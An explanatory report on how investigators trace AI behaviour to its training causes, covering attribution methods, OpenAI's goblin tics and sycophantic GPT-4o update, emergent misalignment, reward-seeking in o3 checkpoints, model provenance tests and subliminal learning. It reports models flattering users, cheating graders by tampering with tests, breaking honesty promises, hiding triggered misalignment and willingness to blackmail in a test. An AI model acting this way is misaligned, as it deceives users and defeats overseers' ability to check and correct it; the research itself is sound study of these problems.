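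The first test was to rank training steps by how much they had contributed. Precision was the share of a method's top picks that were boosted rollouts. The targeted methods, which included versions of TRAK and TracIn, had more than four times the precision expected by chance. Nautiyal then added a control that ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without using any information about QZXBT.

| Run | Best targeted method | Gradient size alone | Chance |
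|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.086 |

The control did better than every targeted method in two of the three runs. This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and learns only from differences between the scores. If all the answers get the same score, the gradient is zero. The bonus created such differences, so gradient size identified the steps in which the model learned anything, and the targeted methods had found little more than that. Among the early steps that changed the weights, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. None could have done much better, because this version of the test gave all the rollouts in a step the same score.

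Nautiyal therefore scored rollouts one by one at a checkpoint from step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of outputs contained QZXBT, so an output without it was unusual for this model. A crude measure of fluency, the average probability the model gave an output's tokens, identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method did on the same outputs.

After correcting for fluency, he compared two signals: whether a rollout's gradient pointed in the direction of the behaviour, and how large the gradient was. He did this in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, and size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. Run 0 alone would have suggested that size was informative and direction worthless, while run 1 alone would have suggested the opposite. With a fresh batch of outputs from the same run-1 model, the score for direction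 fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not distinguishable from chance.

Nautiyal found one signal in all three runs when he compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with a target built from places where the word actually occurred in the model's answers. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When he built the target instead by putting the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. As in the benchmark of invented facts, the useful evidence was in a few tokens, and scoring the whole text obscured it.

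It is uncertain how much this applies to larger models. Nautiyal used one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, and points out that an ordinary text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the rollouts responsible. A tendency to agree with customers has no such marker to search for. He also scored new individual rollouts instead of the originals, because his training logs had kept only hashes, short fingerprints that can't be turned back into text.

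### How far the methods agree

When no one knows the true cause, an investigator might try several methods and trust the result if they agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, examined how often such methods agree. They compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity measured by separate text-comparison models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

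One test uses one method's scores for two documents to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text similarity. The overall rankings from gradients and from text similarity were almost uncorrelated.

Even closely related methods can rank documents differently. Among the gradient methods, including H⁻¹ changed the ranking so much that it hardly correlated with the ranking from plain gradients, although each ranking still predicted well which of two documents the other would place higher. Both can be true because the prediction test fits a separate coefficient for each query, and that coefficient may be negative, so a ranking in exactly the reverse order would count as a perfect predictor.

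Agreement between methods in the same family is weak confirmation, since two gradient methods can miss the same things. An investigator should expect methods from different families to disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company that wanted to clear its forum data, for example, could report the one method that gave that data a low score. An auditor can guard against this by naming the method before seeing the results.

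### Matching text and causes

BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that uses no gradients, was the most reliable method in the benchmark of invented facts. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It did well because each invented function had a unique name. But BM25 finds text that resembles an answer, and resemblance alone doesn't show that the text caused the answer.

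Matlin and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which traces how training data shaped a behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output. Corroborative attribution can help a reader check a claim about blood thinners, for example, by finding a document that supports it, whether or not the model learned the claim from that document.

Even finding documents that support a model's answer is difficult. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine models further on these articles. They also made look-alikes with the same topic, name and style, but with the facts needed to answer the test questions deleted or altered. Matching the topic alone would not distinguish these from the originals. The best of 11 existing search methods placed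 a true source among its first ten results for 37.3% of answers. A ranking program that Li and colleagues trained, partly on such look-alikes, did so for 52.2%.

Even a method that scored perfectly on this test would not have identified a cause. The nine models were trained on paraphrases of the articles as well as the originals, so deleting the one document that a method found would probably not have changed the model's answer.

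Conversely, a document can contribute to an answer without supporting it. Matlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model learned general patterns about names and relations from influential examples that did not state the fact in question. For example, a model might guess that an unfamiliar person named Giovanni is from Italy because it has read about hundreds of Italians with that name.

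In the pharmacy case, a word search for blood thinners would almost certainly find the forum posts about blood thinners and dental work. If the assistant approved the customer's plan because raters had rewarded agreement in conversations about holidays and kitchen renovations, the search would miss those conversations. The forum posts would look like the obvious cause, but removing them would not change the assistant's behaviour. A word search is still an inexpensive way to list examples to test in a retraining experiment.

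### The Navier–Stokes prompts

In September 2026 the same problem came up in a public dispute about the origin of a mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof won wide attention for solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

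Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They used several language models, including OpenAI's Codex, and entered all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the company's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his statement in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

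In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though this was unlikely. But the next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told The New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the preceding two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise.

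The two statements are compatible because the second, firmer denial covers only two months. Buckmaster says the collaboration had lasted most of a year, so that denial does not cover the earlier prompts. It does cover August, when, he says, the decisive progress came.

Comparing the proofs cannot show whether OpenAI's model learned from the draft. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to earlier public work by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so any resemblance between OpenAI's proof and Buckmaster's may come from that work. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, but a model can learn something useful from a draft and still produce a different proof.

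Outsiders couldn't run an attribution method either, because the model was internal and they had neither its weights nor its training data. Even with full access, they would face the redundancy problem, since the public papers and the private drafts contained some of the same ideas. A retraining experiment would mean building the model again without the drafts, then repeating a search that took about 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output. If the second search failed, the reason might be chance rather than the missing drafts. A dated list of what went into training would be far more useful because it would show whether the drafts were included. If they weren't, that would rule out training as the route.

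OpenAI acknowledges that the pair's work did influence the result in one way. The company started its effort on 1 September partly because of a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Without their work, OpenAI might not have tried the problem that week.

### Searching the data in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training on their articles without permission. Unlike Buckmaster, lawyers for The Times and the Daily News were given a way to search OpenAI's training data for the newspapers' articles. In 2024 OpenAI provided two virtual machines for the search, which are computers the lawyers could use under OpenAI's control.

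In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and original file names. The lawyers said they therefore couldn't use it to determine where the copied articles had gone into OpenAI's models, though they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a change of settings that the publishers had asked for.

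An inspection like this can establish that an article was in the training data, and which model's data it was in. That is useful in a copyright case, where the copying itself is at issue. The pharmacy's investigator would also need to know whether the text affected an answer, which she can't learn by searching the files.

The litigation has since moved on to whether the training was lawful. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the training was fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The federal government supports them, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, while the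 news organisations have asked the judge not to find fair use. The judge can rule on fair use without knowing which articles influenced which answers.

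## How fine-tuning and reward signals spread beyond their target

Unlike the publishers' lawyers, who knew which articles to search for, the pharmacy's investigator may not know what to look for, because training often changes a model's behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. OpenAI was able to trace a spread of this kind in the spring of 2026 because it had kept the rewards as well as the text.

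### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started earlier.

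Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

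OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the numbers had grown from one model to the next. The system prompt alone might also have caused this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. If it had not matched the tasks, a few well-written fantasy stories could have made goblins look highly rewarded. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the versions with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

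OpenAI had applied this reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared in rollouts without the prompt. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had doubled from 2% to 4%, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

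The habit could then spread further, because developers often use a model's rollouts as fine-tuning examples. Some of the rewarded rollouts mentioned goblins, so a model fine-tuned on them would mention goblins more often, and those outputs could end up in the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

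OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex's prompt. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

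Four kinds of records made the tracing possible:

- conversation data that showed which personality the user had chosen
- the text of the rollouts, with the score from each reward signal
- measurements from successive points in training
- the fine-tuning examples, in a form that staff could search

The separate scores were especially useful because, with only a total score for each rollout, OpenAI might have seen that training favoured goblins but not which signal was responsible. The text was also essential, since nobody could have searched the original rollouts for a word in the BehaviorTrace experiment, whose logs kept only hashes.

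About five months passed between the first measurement and the published explanation. OpenAI doesn't say when it made the discovery, and part of the delay was because it thought in November that the goblins weren't urgent. They were also easy to measure, since a program can count how often a word appears.

OpenAI presents strong evidence that the Nerdy reward led to the goblin mentions, but it doesn't report retraining without that reward, so nobody has measured how many would have appeared anyway. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, or how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from reused outputs.

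The difference matters for the repair, because deleting every example that contains a goblin may not remove the habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined several unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned but not trained further, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Another model, the teacher, had written the answers used for fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove these traits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. An investigator who tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that those examples didn't matter. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

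### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In the goblin case, the same odd word appeared in training and in use, which made the connection easy to see. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that the behaviour in use can look nothing like the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance recommending something dangerous or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

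The researchers chose the eight questions, so 20% is not the rate to expect in ordinary conversation. In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so coding examples alone didn't cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class didn't produce it either. That code was just as unsafe, but the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was from examples that showed only how it wrote code.

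The pharmacy's investigator would probably search the fine-tuning data for medical advice, or at least for bad advice, and pass over thousands of programming exercises. Even if she found them, she could not tell from a scan for insecure code whether they were harmful, because that depended on what the user had asked for.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The model gave misaligned answers mostly when the trigger was present, and otherwise looked normal. Someone who tried to reproduce a complaint without the trigger could conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

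Later research confirms that the effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied considerably from question to question. They looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but did not find a convincing one. The model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the damage depends partly on the model's earlier training, so an investigator who has only the fine-tuning examples would miss part of the cause.

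Good behaviour can spread in the same way, and developers can make use of this. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when users tried to undermine them.

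### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The pharmacy's assistant behaved similarly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that teams build such updates by testing many small adjustments to training separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it for launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened its primary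 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

That last fact weakens the claim that each change was harmless alone. If nobody was measuring sycophancy, a single change could have increased it a lot and still have looked beneficial. The changes may have caused the fault only in combination, several may have each added a little, or one bad change may have caused it alone. OpenAI's account is compatible with all three explanations. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each, and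 it published no such results.

OpenAI repaired the model before it could fully explain the fault. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May, after the rollback, it was still trying to fully understand what had gone wrong.

### Two changes that fail only together

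Two changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. As a made-up example, suppose a developer's primary reward signal scores a frank answer 10 points higher than a flattering one. Change A adds a signal that favours the flattering answer by 6 points, and so does change B. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 2.

| Change A | Change B | Frank answer's lead | Answer that training favours |
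|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Frank |
| Yes | No | 4 | Frank |
| No | Yes | 4 | Frank |
| Yes | Yes | −2 | Flattering |

Either change alone would leave the model frank, but both together would teach it to flatter. A test that only checks whether the model is frank would pass the model after A alone or B alone. A developer who also measured the lead would see it drop from 10 to 4 after either change, and would have reason to worry about adding the other.

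The blame is hard to divide afterwards. Suppose the model flatters in 5% of answers in the first three rows and in 40% in the last. Removing either A or B from the combined model lowers the rate by 35 percentage points. These two effects add up to 70 points, but the total increase is only 35. Holding A and B each half responsible would be a convention rather than something the developer had measured.

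Either rock was enough to break the bottle, so removing one made no difference. Here the fault requires both A and B, so removing either one prevents it. An investigator who starts from the faulty model and removes one change at a time will therefore catch A and B, but will miss changes that, like the rocks, are each enough on their own. A developer can catch those by starting from the old model and adding one change at a time, but this test will miss A and B.

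Only testing every combination is certain to catch both, and ten changes have 1,024 combinations. Each combination needs its own training run, because nobody can work out the effect of two changes together from the effect of each alone. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the training stages after the long-document stage took about nine days. At that speed, 1,024 runs one after another would take about 25 years, and running each combination with three random seeds would take about 75.

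An investigator can get by with fewer runs if she accepts some risk:

| What she trains | Runs | At nine days each | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty model with one change left out at a time | 10 | 3 months | Faults for which either of two changes is enough |
| No changes, each change alone, and every pair | 56 | 17 months | Faults that need three or more changes |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 25 years | Nothing, apart from chance |

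She can also search by halving, as engineers do with ordinary software. She puts the ten changes in order and trains a model with the first five. If the model is frank, she adds more changes, and if it flatters, she removes some. After at most four runs, she knows which change triggers the flattery when they are added in that order. She keeps that change in and repeats the search among the earlier ones, which finds its partner in at most four more runs. Eight runs are therefore enough to find a pair that causes the flattery, provided no other change hides it. Entanglement makes this assumption risky, since a third change might make the model franker and mask the pair's effect.

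### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Traits become common gradually during training, but the arithmetic treats training as either on or off. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study which training pressures make a trait more common. They complain that qualitative arguments dominate this discussion, and propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures as measurable quantities. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

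In a much simpler model, a trait starts out in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and rollouts with the trait score slightly better than the others, so each training step multiplies the odds of the trait (the number of rollouts with it divided by the number without it) by 1.05. After 50 steps the trait appears in about 1% of rollouts, which a tester could easily overlook. After 100 steps it appears in 12%, after 150 in 60%, and after 200 in 95%. The pressure is the same throughout, so anyone looking for whatever changed between steps 100 and 150 would find nothing.

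This may also be why goblins became more common by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If a trait is rare in both settings and training multiplies its odds by the same factor in each, the two rates grow by nearly the same proportion, even though the setting that never earned the reward starts from a lower rate.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of tasks. In the simple model, let the 200 steps cover ten kinds of tasks, with 20 steps for each. A trick that helps with only one kind gains from 20 steps and rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A strategy that helps with all ten gains from all 200 steps and reaches 95%, if what the model learns on one kind of task carries over fully to the others. Working out what the grader wants, and doing that, is such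 a strategy. (The grader is the program or model that scores the rollouts.)

This complicates the pharmacy's case because there may be no particular set of examples about agreement to find. The assistant may have learned to do whatever a grader would probably like, and predicted that a grader would like agreement, rather than learning to agree with customers as such.

### What saved checkpoints reveal

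A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developer intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a method for telling them apart and applies it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

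Researchers changed what a model believed about the preferences of its grader and of OpenAI's leadership, then observed whether its behaviour followed. They had a language model write thousands of made-up documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

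| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

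The documents have to describe how the grader's wishes differ from another party's. In preliminary tests, when the documents described only one party's wishes, the models guessed that the others wanted the same. A model that starts writing its code the way the grader likes might then be trying to please users instead. Højmark and colleagues tested documents with contrasting wishes on three models that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, this method identified the right party each time.

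Late checkpoints might simply believe documents more readily, so a control experiment used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tests. During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training. This makes it much more likely that reinforcement learning increased the model's attention to the grader specifically.

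An auditor can use the method after training, even if nobody suspected reward-seeking while o3 was being trained, as long as someone saved the checkpoints. The method also does not rely on the model's written reasoning, which can omit any mention of the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

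The o3 checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaved. Comparing two checkpoints also does not show which tasks or rewards in between caused the change. One likely cause is reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score, for example by tampering with a test. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat in this way. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

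*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) was the first attempt to find the same trend in another model. It tested Olmo 3's public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking. Other people can check the Olmo result because vigji released the code, the documents and every output. To check the o3 result, they would need checkpoints that OpenAI has not made public.

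The number of checkpoints a developer saves also matters, because the pressure on a trait can reverse during training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden traits passed from a model acting as judge to the model it scored, and tracks how closely the judge's scores lined up with the trait during training. In one run, this measure was negative early on, at −0.10 and −0.18, but had reached +0.24 by step 72 and +0.28 by step 79. An investigator with only an early checkpoint would have concluded that the judge was pushing the model away from the trait.

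## Tracing weights inherited from other models

A developer can save every reward, rollout and checkpoint and still not find the source of a behavior, because the model may have had it before the developer began training. Many companies start from a model that somebody else built. If the pharmacy's assistant was made this way, its agreeable manner may have come from the earlier model. The investigator then needs the assistant's lineage, the chain of earlier models that its weights or training examples came from.

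There are four main ways to make a new model from an old one.

| Method | What the new model gets from the old one | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, which further training then adjusts | Weights that still resemble the parent's, in the same order |
| Merging | Weights from several models, averaged or joined layer by layer | Resemblance to more than one parent |
| Compression | Some of the layers and units, or all the weights in rounded form | A match wherever something survives |
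| Distillation | Outputs, which serve as training examples | Similar behaviour, but no shared weights |

A model can inherit its weights from one model and learn behavior from another model's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The fine-tuned models learned R1's way of reasoning, but an investigator who compared only weights would trace them to Qwen and miss R1's influence.

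### Who knows which part of the history

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Organisation A trains a large language model. Organisation B, the app's developer, fine-tunes it on datasets from two unrelated hospitals, C and D.

Suppose the app's summaries leave out patients' allergies. A knows what it used for pretraining and whether its model descends from an earlier one. B knows how it fine-tuned the model and, if it has a copy of A's original, can compare the two to see whether the fault appeared after fine-tuning. Each hospital knows how its staff wrote its records, but not what the other supplied. Hopkins and colleagues draw such chains as graphs, with an arrow from each component to anything made from it. They note that an organisation typically knows the components it used directly, and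 sometimes what those came from, but not the whole graph.

B may also blame the wrong source if one of its sources influenced another. Hospital C's doctors might have written their notes with another product built on A's model, and that product might also have tended to leave out allergies. B would see the fault in the hospital's data and blame the hospital, although A's model had introduced it. Taking the finished model apart wouldn't show B where the fault came from. Hopkins and colleagues compare such a model to a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated the way Lego bricks can.

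Asking each supplier for an explanation is of limited help. In a case study of a hiring tool, Hopkins and colleagues found that when a company has to base its explanation on those of its suppliers, accuracy falls as the supply chain gets longer or wider.

### Comparing weights

An investigator who has the weights of two models can test whether they are related without asking anyone. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the two models started training from independent random weights, then checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption.

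The test relies on the order of the hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping units 7 and 12 together with all their connections leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two models that started from separate random weights would therefore develop similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's units in its parent's order, so it tends to have similar units in the same positions as its parent.

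1. In one layer of each model, take the list of weights that feeds each unit.
2. Pair the units of one model with those of the other so that the paired lists are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how far the pairs are in order, with unit 1 paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of units and d is the difference in position within a pair.
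4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of one model pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 of the other. The squared differences add up to 14, so r is 0.3, which is unremarkable. If all five pair in order, r is 1. Under the null hypothesis every order is equally likely, so a perfect match has a 1 in 120 chance. Layers in real models have thousands of units, and with just ten the chance is already 1 in 3.6 million.

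Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had received a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of Llama 2's own total. A similar comparison of larger models confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. The investigator can also choose the rate of false alarms by setting the p-value threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, one unrelated pair in 1,000 would look related.

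Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many language models, two tables of weights feed the same units, and a shuffle that preserves the output has to rearrange both tables in the same way. The test matches the two models' units using each table separately, then checks whether the two sets of matches agree. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced a layer and trained the replacement from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and the researchers used it to identify which layers Meta had kept when it cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model down to 3 billion. The second test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models its results were spread about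 as evenly as true p-values would be.

Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Both also treat a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, since the two began from different random weights. A match would show the pharmacy's investigator where the assistant came from, but she would have to put the customer's question to the ancestor to learn whether the fault came from there too.

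### Comparing outputs

The pharmacy rents its model and can't see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a provenance test for this situation that needs only the ability to send prompts. The test relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models that are not the suspect's ancestors. She avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. She then counts how often each of the other models produces the same next token as the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the possible parent agrees with the suspect no more often than that control does. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible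 parent only if she rejects all of these hypotheses, with a correction for multiple tests that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the possible parent agrees with the suspect 45% of the time, the closest control 40%, and every other control at most 30%. The p-value for the comparison with the closest control is about 0.012, so the result counts as showing descent. If the percentages were the same over only 300 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.11 and the tester could draw no conclusion.

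On two collections totaling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of its positive verdicts were right. On the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of positive verdicts that were right from 95% to 92%, because the extra prompts revealed small similarities that were real but unrelated to descent. The test's 5% limit covers only similarities that arise by chance, and two medical models can resemble each other because they learned from similar texts.

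The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of positive verdicts on the larger collection were correct. That collection included specialised models, and a coding model will look like the child of any other coding model if all the controls are general chatbots. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a true parent. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against someone who deliberately disguises a model's outputs.

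A developer that logged the order of its training examples can get much firmer evidence from a suspect model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. The developer checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples from late in the developer's own training run. If the developer shuffled its data, as most do, an unrelated model should show this pattern only by chance, even if it was trained on the same texts. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. A developer can easily log the order during training but can't reconstruct it from the finished model.

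### A preference for wolves, learned from numbers

Distillation can pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the training examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

Nief and colleagues told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the prompt about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. When the teacher loved wolves, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% of answers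 to as much as 50.4% with the model's standard system prompt.

A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and the teacher moves a small distance v away. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about Jv, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv. The dot product of this direction with v is |Jv|², which is never negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. This holds whatever the outputs are about, even if they are lists of numbers. If the models start from unrelated weights, v is large and the argument fails.

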